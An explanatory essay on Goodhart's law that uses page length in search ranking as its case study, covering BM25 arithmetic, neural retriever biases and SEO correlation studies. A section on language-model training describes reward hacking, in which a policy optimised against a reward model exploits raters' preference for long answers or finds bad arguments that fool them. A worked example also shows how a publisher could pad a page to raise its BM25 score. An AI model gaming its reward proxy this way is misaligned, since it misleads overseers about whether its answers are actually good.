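# Over-optimising a proxy: page length in web search and the objectives of learning systems

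## Goals, proxies and why optimisation separates them

Over-optimisation occurs when people or machines pursue a measurable quantity in place of a goal that is hard to measure, and pursue it so hard that increasing the quantity no longer advances the goal. Economists encountered this failure in monetary policy and AI researchers in the training of language models, and most of them call the underlying regularity Goodhart's law. Text length is a good case study because a computer can count the words of a page or an answer exactly and with little computation, whereas finding out whether those words helped anybody is slow and open to dispute.

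Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a reader who wants a good omelette recipe and an early search engine that can only count how often a page contains the word "omelette". Counting works well at first, because pages with recipes mention omelettes often and pages about dogs rarely do. A few results may only quote the saying that nobody makes an omelette without breaking eggs, but the reader can scroll past those.

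The goal here is a page that serves the reader. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the engine maximises instead, in this case the number of times "omelet" appears on the page. Real keyword formulas are more careful than a bare count, but they also score something other than usefulness. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a process searches for high values of the proxy. An engine that sorts the whole web by this count applies far more pressure than a person who skims ten pages and keeps the one with the highest count. Over-optimisation begins where further gains on the proxy stop helping the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, count further optimisation as over-optimisation whether it achieves nothing or does harm.

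The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. She was following Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The psychologist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea before any of them. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

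*Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) describes the episode at the Bank of England that led to Goodhart's remark. In 1970 he and his colleagues found a fairly stable relation between the amount of money the public held and the level of incomes and interest rates. The Bank chose a broad measure of money as its main indicator, and used the finding as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending. Within a couple of years broad money was growing far faster than the equation predicted, while the equation for a narrower measure still worked. Much the same happened in most developed countries, and the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the banks, which were newly free to compete and offered such high interest on deposits that some customers could arguably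 profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The original relation had been real, but it described banks working under the old rules. Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia.

### What selection does to an honest error

Nobody has to change their behaviour for a proxy to disappoint, as a little arithmetic shows. Write the proxy as the goal plus an error, U = V + D. For the omelette page, V is how good the recipe is and D is everything else that moves the word count. Suppose that V and D are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0. Then a page with proxy score u has an expected goal value of

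E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)).

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, a page that scores 3 has an expected goal value of 1.5, and on average the other 1.5 is error. If the error instead has a variance of 10, a page that scores 11 has an expected goal value of 11 × 1/11 = 1, and on average the other 10 points are error. That is still better than a page picked at random, which has an expected goal value of 0, but much worse than a reader could get by judging recipes directly. Under these assumptions, about one page in 2,200 scores 11 or more. A reader who could see recipe quality and chose from the best one in 2,200 would get a page with a goal value of at least 3.3.

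Auction theorists know a version of this as the winner's curse. If several bidders each make an unbiased guess at what an item is worth, the winner probably guessed too high. The optimiser's curse extends the point to any choice among uncertain options, and it is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, gives a numerical example. Five actions are each worth $10, and the chooser's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth minus $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but on these figures the action that looks best comes from the bad group about nine times in ten, because that group has the largest overestimates. With fifty of each kind, it practically always does, because the largest overestimate tends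 to grow with the number of options.

Plain noise can cause only limited trouble, though. If the error follows the same bell curve for every page, the page with the highest score is still the best choice. Arbital credits this observation to Scott Garrabrant. The reader should discount the score heavily but still choose that page. Something else has to go wrong for the goal to fall while the proxy rises, and according to the article, nobody had yet set out the exact conditions convincingly.

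### Choosing pages and making pages

The calculations above assume a fixed set of pages. This was roughly true of the early web, which kept the word count useful. People wrote pages for their own purposes and had no reason to repeat "omelet" five hundred times, so frequent use of the word did suggest a recipe.

Among all possible pages, the number of times a page uses the word "omelet" is a very poor guide to its relevance, because the pages with the highest counts contain nothing but that word. This did no harm while such pages didn't exist. But once large numbers of people began to search by keyword, a seller of Viagra could gain visitors by adding a few paragraphs of "omelet omelet omelet" to his sales page.

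The spammer tests the proxy much harder than the engine did by sorting. The engine sorts pages that somebody has already written, whereas the spammer searches every page he can imagine for ones with a high count, and he has no reason to care whether the recipe is any good. In the notation above, he can set D to almost any value he likes with almost no effort. Raising V would take more work, since a person would have to cook the omelette and see how it came out. So when there is a reward for a high score, most of the effort goes into D.

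The same problem arises in computer security. A program might run on random input until the end of the universe without revealing its protected data, but that would be weak evidence that it is secure, because an attacker constructs the one improbable message that works, sometimes by relying on a property of the machine that its designers did not know about. Likewise, a proxy's behaviour on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how it will behave once somebody starts building cases to score well on it.

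### Four ways the link fails

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who has a true goal G but can act only on a metric M, and who accepts every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold. Their examples involve wind speeds and school tests. The page-length examples below are invented, and assume an editor or search engine that treats longer pages as better.

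Regressional Goodhart is the effect shown in the omelette arithmetic, where selecting for a high score also selects for noise. The model is M = G + normal(μ, σ²), in which the metric equals the goal plus a random error. If a page's length reflects how thoroughly the author covered the subject, plus accidents such as a chatty style or a long legal notice, an editor who keeps only the longest pages gets more thoroughness than average, but also more chattiness. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, since any inexact metric diverges from the goal in its tail. An online reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this does not feel like what the original law was about. The objection seems fair, because Goodhart's banks changed what they did, whereas here nothing changes and the editor only overestimates how thorough the chosen pages are. The regressional effect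 is probably best treated as a discount that applies to every proxy, even when nothing else has gone wrong.

Extremal Goodhart concerns proxy values higher than any that people saw when they checked the proxy. One version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, arises because people fit a simple rule to a narrow range. Suppose a page of L thousand words is worth 10L − L² points to its reader. An editor who has only seen pages of up to 1,000 words will find that a straight line of 10 points per thousand words fits well, because the squared term is small in that range. At 1,000 words the line predicts 10 points and the true value is 9. At 5,000 words it predicts 50, but the page is worth 25, which is the maximum. At 10,000 words it predicts 100, but the page is worth nothing.

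In the other version, a change of regime, the relation between the measure and the goal differs on either side of a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant write G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M exceeds a. Below some length, nearly every cookery page might be the work of a person writing about food, while above it most might be text that a program has scraped and joined together. An editor who checked only pages below that length could have the relation exactly right for them and still choose badly, because choosing for length takes her above it.

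A fixed budget can produce a similar reversal. A writer with one working day can spend it testing a recipe or adding words. At modest lengths, longer pages tend to come with more testing, because testing gives the writer more to write about. But writing the longest page the day allows leaves no time for testing. Weak pressure towards length therefore improves the page, but strong pressure ruins it, a pattern that plain noise cannot produce.

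Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, not just choose among existing options. Suppose that expertise makes pages both longer and better, and that length by itself does nothing for the reader. An editor who picks the longest submissions from a pile will tend to get better pages, because experts tend to write the longest ones. If she instead tells every contributor to write at least 2,000 words, she sets M directly without changing anyone's expertise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. She might also intervene on a variable between the goal and the metric. If careful testing leads to long notes, and long notes lead to long articles, then demanding longer notes gives her longer articles without any more testing.

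Or she could act on the shared cause by hiring only experts, which does improve the pages. But once every author is equally expert, the remaining differences in length come from wordiness and chance, so she can no longer use length to judge which page is better, and selecting further for it is useless. This can happen even if she understood correctly how the variables relate, because her own action changes the relation.

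Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with a different goal. In the simplest model, the search engine's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is usefulness and X is padding, meaning text that raises the score without informing anyone, measured relative to the average page. A publisher has a separate goal, G_A, which might be advertising income. Knowing how the engine scores pages, he favours those with a high value of M_A = G_A × X, which combine heavy advertising with heavy padding. Over all pages, X averages zero and M_A has no correlation with advertising income, so M_A alone would be a poor basis for choosing pages. But the engine helps him by discarding low-scoring pages. The remaining pages have more padding than average, and among them M_A does correlate with advertising income.

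A regulator can also create the adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them. In the model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's own goal, and the agent then increases some cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored. Length has served as such a metric outside publishing too. According to Arbital, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which rewards writing ten lines where three would do. If search ranking rewards length, the neglected cause for a recipe site that depends on search traffic could be a long story about the author's grandmother, placed above the ingredients. A model of this kind can't establish whether ranking does reward length.

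According to the same online reply, "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The complaint is reasonable because an adversary can add to the noise, push pages into unfamiliar extremes or set the metric directly, so the label describes who is acting more than how the metric stops tracking the goal. The category is still worth keeping separate in practice because publishers, unlike noise, adapt when the search engine changes its formula.

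### How a learning system gets its objective

Machine learning researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, such as an answer to a question. The reward is a number that the training process attaches to each output, and training adjusts the policy so that high-reward outputs become more likely. For a chess program the reward can simply be the result of the game. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models show people pairs of answers and record which one they prefer, many thousands of times. From these comparisons they train a separate model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73 per cent chance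 of being preferred. Developers then train the policy to raise these scores, on far more answers than the raters could read. What the person wanted is the goal, the recorded preference is a proxy for it, and the reward model's score is a proxy for the preference. A rater in a hurry may take a long answer for a careful one, and the reward model will learn that habit too. Because the policy composes new text, training searches among possible answers much as the spammer searched among possible pages, although nobody involved need intend any deception. Yudkowsky argues that people can tell good arguments from bad ones only up to a certain intensity of search, and that a strong enough search for high ratings will find bad arguments that fool them. Others reply that developers can get a useful system without searching that hard. The disagreement is partly about quantities, and researchers have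 measured how far training can go before the true score starts to fall, in an experiment where they knew the true score.

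## Length in a standard ranking formula

A search engine that scores pages by counting query words gives long pages an advantage. Singhal, Buckley and Mitra (1996), in *Pivoted Document Length Normalization*, give two reasons. Long documents tend to repeat themselves, which raises a query word's term frequency (the number of times it occurs in the document). They also contain a wider range of words, so they match more queries, sometimes by accident. A 300-page cookbook will probably mention omelettes more often than a one-page omelette recipe, and it may also match a search for bicycle repair because of an anecdote that mentions it.

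Early researchers could easily overlook document length. According to HathiTrust's *Available Indexes*, a page from a digital library of scanned books, Gerard Salton and Chris Buckley once compared 287 ways of weighting words on six test collections of abstracts, each 25 to 50 words long. By the mid-1990s researchers were testing on full texts of very different lengths, and correcting for length had become a standard part of a ranking function. The test documents included news agency reports and Wall Street Journal articles, whose writers weren't trying to please a search engine, so the problem arose before there was anyone to exploit it.

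How strong the correction should be depends on why some documents are longer than others. Stephen Robertson and Stephen Walker, who worked on an experimental search system called Okapi, described two possible reasons in 1994. One is verbosity, where the author uses more words to say the same thing. The extra mentions of a query word then carry no information, and the engine should cancel them out by dividing by the document's length. The other is scope, where the author covers more ground and, in the extreme case, has joined several documents together. A part that matches the query is then as good as it would be on its own page, and dividing by the total length would penalise it for the unrelated text around it. Real collections contain both kinds of long document, which suggests a partial correction.

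Word counts give some clues about verbosity. Singhal and his co-authors imagine two documents that each use a query word five times. In the first, all the other words occur once each, while in the second they also occur five times each. The first is probably more interesting to the searcher because the query word stands out. The researchers therefore compare a word's frequency with the average frequency of all the words in the same document.

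### Comparing retrieved documents with relevant ones

Singhal and colleagues wanted to know how much of an advantage long documents ought to have. They took 741,856 documents from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems, sorted them by length and divided them into bins of a thousand. For fifty queries, human assessors had identified 9,805 pairs of a query and a relevant document, and Singhal and colleagues counted how many of the documents in these pairs fell into each bin. Then they ran the queries through a search system, kept the top thousand results for each, and counted those by bin as well. If the system treats length correctly, the retrieved documents should be spread across the bins in roughly the same proportions as the relevant ones.

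The system used cosine normalisation, which was then the most common correction for document length. This method divides a document's word weights by the square root of the sum of their squares. The system retrieved short documents more often than their relevance justified and long ones less often. Cosine normalisation therefore overcorrected for the tendency to favour long documents in all six of the smaller collections checked.

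Their own remedy keeps the old divisor but tilts it around a pivot, the length at which the two curves cross:

new divisor = (1 − slope) × pivot + slope × old divisor.

A slope of 1 leaves every divisor unchanged, and a slope of 0 gives every document the same divisor, which removes the length correction. The authors describe the slope as a "belief in length". In practice they set the pivot to the average divisor in the collection, 13.36. At a slope of 0.75, a long document's divisor falls from 20 to 18.34, which raises its score by about 9 per cent. A short document's divisor rises from 8 to 9.34, which lowers its score by about 14 per cent.

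At that slope, average precision, which rises as relevant documents move towards the top of the results, improved by 11.7 per cent. They had picked the best slope for those same fifty queries, so the fairer figure is the 10.7 per cent improvement from a slope of 0.70, which they chose using 150 other queries.

The correction created a new problem by scoring documents more than about six times the average length too highly. The cosine divisor grows roughly as the number of different words raised to the power 0.6, whereas the chance of matching a query word grows in direct proportion to that number. The difference hardly matters for most documents, but for the longest ones the divisor is much too small, and adjusting it to favour longer documents made this worse. This is a mild case of extremal Goodhart, since a rule that suited ordinary lengths failed at unusual ones. Replacing the cosine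 divisor with a pivoted count of different words removed most of the excess and brought the total improvement to 18.3 per cent.

The assessors' judgements, treated so far as the goal, are also a proxy. *Document Length Normalization* (Singhal, 1996) reports that in the TREC collection, people were more likely to judge longer documents relevant. This may be because a longer document is more likely to include something on the subject, but a relevance judgement doesn't record how long a reader would need to find it.

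### BM25 and a padded page

The Okapi researchers built a similar partial correction into BM25, which became a standard ranking function and remains a common baseline in search research. For one query word, leaving out a weight that makes rare words count for more, the score is

score = (k1 + 1) × tf / (k1 × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl) + tf).

Here tf is the term frequency, dl is the document's length and avdl is the average document length in the collection. The engine scores a whole query by multiplying each word's score by its rarity weight and adding the results.

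The constant k1 controls how quickly the benefit of repetition levels off. As tf grows, the score approaches k1 + 1, so with k1 = 1.2 it stays below 2.2 however often a word is repeated. This makes the crudest form of the spam described earlier less effective. On a 500-word page in a collection whose pages average 1,000 words, raising mentions of "omelet" from 5 to 500 multiplies a bare word count by a hundred but raises the BM25 score only from 1.913 to 2.197 (with b = 0.75).

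The constant b sets the strength of the length correction, and the bracket that contains it has the same form as the pivoted divisor, with b in place of the slope. The formula ignores length at b = 0 and corrects for it fully at b = 1, so that only the density of the query word matters. Values of b between about 0.5 and 0.8, and of k1 between about 1.2 and 2, have generally worked well in experiments, although the best choice varies with the documents and queries.

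Suppose a publisher has a 500-word page with 5 mentions of the query word. With b = 0.75, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the score is 2.2 × 5 / (1.2 × 0.625 + 5) = 1.913. The publisher pads the page to 2,000 words, either keeping the same rate of mentions or adding none.

| Page | b = 0 | b = 0.75 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words, 5 mentions | 1.774 | 1.913 | 1.964 |
| 2,000 words, 20 mentions | 2.075 | 1.991 | 1.964 |
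| 2,000 words, 5 mentions | 1.774 | 1.549 | 1.486 |

With the usual partial correction for length, padding that never mentions the query word lowers the score from 1.913 to 1.549, but padding that mentions it as often as the original page does raises the score to 1.991. The publisher needn't write anything new, because pasting the same page four times gives the same result. The padding can also mention the word less often than the original and still not lower the score. A 2,000-word page matches the original score with 14 mentions, so the extra 1,500 words need only nine, or about one every 167 words, compared with one every 100 words on the original page.

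The gain from 1.913 to 1.991 is only 4 per cent, though it could still matter between two pages with nearly equal scores. The gain comes from the extra mentions, since BM25 never rewards length itself. Putting 20 mentions into the original 500 words would score higher, at 2.120. However, a publisher who wants many mentions in readable prose will usually need a longer page.

Setting b to 1 removes the reward for proportional padding but also penalises honest authors. If the 2,000-word page with 5 mentions consists of the original omelette recipe and three equally good recipes for other dishes, it serves a reader who wants an omelette about as well as the short page did, yet its score falls from 1.964 to 1.486. The score would fall by the same amount if the other 1,500 words were waffle. The formula uses only the number of mentions and the page length, which are the same for both pages, so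 no value of b can distinguish scope from verbosity. The best b for a collection depends on how much of each it contains, and publishers can change that mixture once they know that the ranking depends on it.

BM25 is a public formula and does not describe how Google ranks pages today. The example shows what one well-known rule would reward, but a publisher can't use it to predict whether a longer page will rank higher in a commercial search engine.

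BM25 has the opposite fault at extreme lengths. Lv and Zhai (2011), in *Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, found that it and other common ranking functions penalise very long documents too heavily, because the length correction can shrink the value of a matching word almost to nothing. With the settings above, a 500-word page that mentions the query word once scores 1.257, while a 100,000-word book that mentions it once scores 0.024, barely more than a book that never mentions it. Lv and Zhai propose a lower bound on a matching word's value, so that a document containing the word always keeps a clear lead over one without it. Singhal and his co-authors had seen a similar effect in 1996 when they measured length in bytes. The problem doesn't seem to have troubled practitioners much. The issue tracker for Apache Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, lists a proposal to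 add Lv and Zhai's fix (*LUCENE 5175*) as minor and unresolved.

### Length bias without a length formula

Many newer search systems use dense retrievers instead of counting words. A dense retriever is a neural network that turns the query and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and ranks documents by how closely their embeddings match the query's. It has no b to set, so any preference about length comes from its design and training. Most dense retrievers that researchers have tested favour short text.

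Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested this with 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. For each question, they compared a sentence containing the answer with the same sentence followed by other text from the article. The retrievers tended to score the single sentence higher, probably because the network compresses the whole document into a list of fixed size, so every unrelated sentence leaves less room for the answer. Scores also rose when a document repeated the name from the question and fell when text was added.

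Many readers prefer a one-sentence answer, and the same preference in a retrieval model is a fault only when it outweighs whether the text answers the question. In a harder test, Fayyaz and his co-authors put the answer between two blocks of four unrelated sentences. They paired this document with a short decoy that repeated the name but did not answer the question. Eight retrieval models ranked the document with the answer above the decoy in between 0.4 and 8 per cent of cases. The decoy was designed to exploit several of the models' weaknesses at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of brevity.

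Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, measured four biases separately across six retrievers. The preference for short documents was the most consistent, ahead of those for early position, repeated names and literal word matches. Having a language model reword the query first, a common step in current systems, weakened the preference for short documents by more than half on their measure. But it remained the strongest of the four, which suggests that much of it comes from how the retrievers represent documents rather than how people phrase queries.

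These experiments use artificial pairs, but the same tendency appears in an ordinary collection. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2024) compares BM25 with five neural systems on 382,545 arguments from debating websites. BM25's top ten results averaged more than 600 words, close to the length of the arguments that people had judged relevant, while the neural systems' averaged less than 350. For a query about privatising social security, one system's first result had a fitting title, but its body was just the word "Pass". In the worst system, 51.6 per cent of the top ten results were texts of under 20 words that nobody had judged relevant, compared with 0.8 per cent for BM25.

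People had never judged some of those texts, so the researchers removed the very short arguments and paid people to supply the missing judgements. All the neural systems improved greatly, but BM25 stayed ahead, at 0.785 against 0.718 for the best of them on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. The very short arguments therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

Thakur and colleagues also tested a rule from retrieval theory that joining copies of a document together should never lower its score. BM25 satisfied the rule in over 99 per cent of cases, and the worst neural system in 35 per cent. They treat the violations as a defect, but the rule still allows the score to rise. In the worked example, repeating the text four-fold raises the score, which satisfies the rule but rewards padding. A designer worried about publishers padding their pages would want a stricter rule, under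 which copying leaves the score unchanged.

Some neural systems favour long text. Multi-vector retrievers keep a separate embedding for each token (a word or part of a word), match each query token with its best counterpart in the document and add up the results. In some of these models, a token's embedding depends only on the text before it, so appending a paragraph keeps all the earlier matches available and can never lower the score. Irrelevant padding, which BM25 penalises, therefore carries no penalty in these models. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, confirmed on a pooled collection of 56,718 passages that a model of this kind retrieves long passages too often.

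In the same small study, a single-vector dense model showed no significant length bias in either direction. This result fits poorly with the earlier findings, but the model was newer and much larger than most of those Fayyaz and his co-authors tested, and the study used natural passages rather than matched pairs. The bias probably depends more on the particular model than on its class.

The effect of document length can also depend on a processing step that users never see. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) tested systems that use a language model to reorder search results, on more than 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. One such method put the short relevant document ahead only 31 per cent of the time, but 59 per cent of the time with a calibration step added.

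Standard tests may not reveal these differences. Many dense retrievers build on BERT, a language model that accepts only 512 tokens by default (*Domain-specific information retrieval*, 2026), so a long page may not fit. *PosIR* (2026) compared the rankings of ten embedding models on a widely used benchmark and on a new one that sorts documents by length. The two rankings agreed fairly well for documents of up to 512 tokens (correlation 0.73), but less and less as documents grew longer. A developer who chooses a model by the older benchmark may be choosing mostly for performance on short texts.

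Researchers have also begun to replace human assessors with language models, whose ratings can depend on length too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model shorten and lengthen passages while keeping their meaning, and had four others rate each version's relevance. Shortening consistently lowered the ratings. Lengthening raised them for passages that started with low ratings, but sometimes lowered them for highly relevant ones. Part of the drop from shortening may be deserved, because a summary nearly always loses some detail and only the model that did the rewriting checked that the meaning had been kept. If the rest is bias, a developer who tunes a search system to get higher ratings from such models will push it towards longer passages, whether or not they help the reader.

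## Do web search engines reward longer pages?

Google doesn't publish its ranking function, so outsiders can't examine it as they can BM25. Marketers have long claimed that Google rewards longer pages. This could mean that pages near the top of the results are longer on average than pages below them, that making a page longer can raise its rank, or that the ranking function uses word count as an input.

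Evidence that high-ranking pages are longer doesn't establish either of the other claims. As in the earlier example of causal Goodhart, expertise may make pages both longer and better, so long pages would rank well even if Google ignored length. Length could also help a page by letting it match more queries, even if Google doesn't use length as an input to its ranking.

### The industry's correlation studies

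Much of the belief that search engines reward longer pages goes back to serpIQ's *How Important is Content Length?*, a 2012 blog post from a company that sold keyword research software. serpIQ averaged the word counts of pages in each of Google's top ten positions and found that pages in tenth place had about 400 fewer words than pages in first. The counts excluded code but included the text in sidebars.

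The company's own figures suggest that the age of a site explains some of the 400-word gap. Ranking pages averaged nearly 2,800 words on domains more than ten years old and about 2,100 on domains between one and ten years old, and the older domains supplied 55 per cent of the pages in the top three positions. If they supplied none of the pages in tenth place, age would account for about 385 words of the gap (0.55 × 700). Their real share was surely higher than zero, so age probably explains only part of the gap. Wikipedia, which serpIQ also mentioned, has very long pages and ranks highly for many queries. For the most competitive queries, ranking pages were 300 to 500 words shorter than for other queries, perhaps because links and reputation mattered more.

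serpIQ still recommended at least 1,500 words for most queries. MySiteAuditor, which provides software for checking web pages, cites the study to explain why its audit mentions 2,000 words. An average taken from pages that already ranked had become a target for people writing new ones.

*We Analyzed 1 Million Google Search Results* (Dean, 2016) found that longer pages ranked significantly better. The average first-page result had 1,890 words, which is the best-known figure cited for the belief that search engines reward length. The analysis excluded pages with fewer than 51 or more than 9,999 words, and used data from four companies that sell software or data to marketers. Brian Dean runs Backlinko, a website about search engine optimisation (SEO), which means changing pages so that they rank higher. He acknowledged that a correlation couldn't identify the cause, and suggested that site owners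 who care about quality might simply write more. He still concluded that "long-form content is best for SEO".

Smart Insights, a marketing website, called the correlation "blatant" and treated the average of 1,890 words for first-page results as further support. But that average can't show that length helps a page reach the first page, since the pages that didn't reach it may have been just as long.

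Backlinko's later analysis of 11.8 million results, by contrast, found no direct relationship between word count and rank within the top ten. Word count was spread evenly across those positions, and the mean for a first-page result was 1,447 words. Backlinko suggests that length may help a page reach the first page without helping it rank higher once there, but testing this would require the lengths of pages that didn't get there. Backlinko's press release, *Backlinks and Content Quality Correlate With Higher Google Rankings*, describes the first page as "predominantly made up of long-form content". The mean doesn't show this, because nine pages of 800 words and one of 7,270 would also average 1,447.

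Another SEO company, CanIRank, found a small effect with almost the opposite shape, in which length fell steeply over the first 20 positions and then flattened out. The choice of queries may explain some of the disagreement. Authority Hacker's *What Scraping & Analyzing 1.1 Million Search Results Taught Us* points out that a large random sample contains many searches for brand names. These have one obvious answer, usually the company's own site, and Google will put it first however long its home page is. The average length for first place can therefore differ from the averages for lower positions for reasons that don't apply to an ordinary publisher.

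Links may also account for much of the pattern. In Backlinko's larger study, the top result had on average 3.8 times as many links from other pages as the results in positions two to ten, and sites with strong links overall tended to rank higher. Orbit Media's *Does Word Count Matter For SEO?* cites figures from the software company Moz in which longer articles attract more links, and suggests that people who put more work into an article also work harder to promote it. Writing more could eventually raise a page's rank if readers link to articles because they are long and thorough, but padding the page will do nothing if effort produces both the length and the links. Length and rank would be correlated in either case, so the correlation can't show which explanation is right.

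Orbit Media also compares pages within a single site, which is closer to the choice a publisher faces. It found that at more than 30 brands, the longest page was never among the five best performers. This is weak evidence, because the longest of hundreds of pages would rarely be in the top five by chance. A more useful example is a client who insisted that a landing page was too short to rank. The top 25 results for the query they wanted averaged 238 words, and the top result had fewer than 50. Most were company home pages. A target of 1,500 or 2,000 words, taken from an average over all queries, would have been badly wrong for that query.

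### A year of product-review searches

The most detailed evidence comes from academics studying spam. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) collected the top 20 results for 7,392 product-review queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They obtained Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service, and also used Bing and DuckDuckGo, whose results were extremely similar to each other. They collected 6.6 million results, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. As a baseline they used ChatNoir, a research search engine built on BM25, which searched 200 million popular web pages.

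Bevendorff and colleagues averaged the features of the pages that Google and Bing ranked at each position from 1 to 20. They left out pages with more than 40 affiliate links, which pay the publisher a commission when a reader buys something. Better-ranked pages had longer main text on average, with a correlation between average length and rank of r = −0.98, where rank 1 is best and −1 would be a perfect straight line. The averages lay roughly between 1,200 and 2,000 words. When the researchers instead used length to predict rank, the averages still correlated at −0.91, but the line was almost flat and stayed close to rank 10, the middle of the range.

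These results are compatible because a correlation of averages shows how neatly the averages line up and ignores how widely individual pages scatter around them. Suppose that length falls by b words with each place down the rankings, that pages at the same rank have a standard deviation of σ words, and that each average covers n pages. The expected correlation is then roughly

r = −b × s / √(b² × s² + σ² / n),

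where s = 5.77 is the standard deviation of the numbers 1 to 20. As an invented example, let the average be 2,000 words at rank 1 and fall by 40 words per place to 1,240 at rank 20, while individual lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000. With 10,000 pages in each average, the scatter shrinks to 20 words and the correlation is −0.996. For individual pages, n = 1 and the correlation is −0.11, so rank accounts for only about 1.3 per cent of the variation in length. In the other direction, a page with an extra 1,000 words would on average rank only a third of a place higher. Collecting more pages would bring r even closer to −1 without making length any better at predicting where one page will rank.

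The type of page may explain why highly ranked pages are longer on average. The share of pages that looked like reviews also rose towards the top of the rankings (r = −0.98). Someone who searches for "best anvils" presumably wants a review, and an article comparing ten anvils will probably be longer than a shop's list of them. An engine that put reviews above shops would produce the trend in length without using length as a factor. Highly ranked pages also had more affiliate links (r = −0.99) and more headings relative to their paragraphs. Because these features change together, the averages can't show which of them, if any, affects the ranking.

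The extra length did not clearly reflect better reviews either. From looking at the pages, Bevendorff and colleagues suspected that many were lists of products with a little filler text for each. They also measured the ratio of distinct words to total words and treated a low ratio as a sign of poor quality. But this ratio tends to fall as any text gets longer, because writers reuse words, so it may make long pages look worse than they are.

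The comparison with BM25 concerned affiliate links. Pages containing them made up 29 per cent of results on Startpage, 42 per cent on Bing and 18 per cent on ChatNoir, but only 2.35 per cent of the underlying collection. Publishers who earn commission have good reason to optimise for Google and Bing, which could explain why those engines return more of their pages than ChatNoir does. However, ChatNoir also returned fewer reviews of any kind (39 per cent of results, against 54 per cent on Startpage), so it may have been worse at finding what the user wanted.

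Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results after an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages dropped, then rose again before the next update. Bing reduced its figure by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023, though from a much higher level. Google's top results still tended to contain more affiliate links, but in the last two collections the average fell by about 0.07 links per place down the rankings, compared with about 0.20 earlier. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that Google's results had improved somewhat over the year but that most updates had only a short-lived effect. They tracked affiliate links and vocabulary over time, so their results don't show whether the relation between length and rank also changed.

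Later data on a newer part of Google's results show almost no relation with page length. Ahrefs' *Short vs. Long Content in AI Overviews* examined 174,048 pages cited in the AI-written summaries that Google places above some results. More than half had fewer than 1,000 words, and the correlation between length and citation was 0.04. Because the sample includes only cited pages, this correlation is presumably with the order in which the summaries cite them. It can't show whether long pages are more likely than short ones to be cited at all, and Google may choose pages for its summaries differently from how it ranks ordinary results.

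### Google's denials and its internal documents

Google has denied for years that it prefers a particular page length. When Google (2022) announced an update against unhelpful content, it listed signs that a publisher was writing for search engines. One was writing to a certain word count because the publisher believed Google preferred it, and Google added, "No, we don't". In August 2024 John Mueller, who answers publishers' questions for Google, wrote that "Nobody at Google counts the links or the words on your blog posts". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2024) reports his remark and lists similar statements going back to 2014.

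These denials don't rule out an indirect benefit from length. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* states that length "alone doesn't matter for ranking purposes", but adds that a page with more varied words has more chances to appear in search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google SEO Starter Guide To Be Cut In Half* reports that Gary Illyes, another Google employee, made the same point when the company was planning to shorten that guide. He asked how a page could rank for words that were no longer on it. Extra words may bring in visitors from other queries without necessarily raising the page's rank for its main one.

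Google's public statements aren't conclusive, because telling publishers exactly what it measures would help them manipulate the rankings. In May 2024 the marketer Rand Fishkin of SparkToro heard from someone who claimed to have a large leak of documentation from Google's search division. CXOToday's *Google Confirms Rankings Doc Leak* reports that Google confirmed the leak, and that the documents described an older version of the system and contained no code. GPP's *Trash or treasure?* (2024) reports that they ran to about 2,500 pages and listed 14,014 attributes. The list shows what Google may be able to record about a page, but without the code nobody can tell from it which attributes affect the ranking or by how much. Search Engine Journal also warned that commentators had paid too little attention to context, and linked the leak to a Google Cloud product for storing and searching documents.

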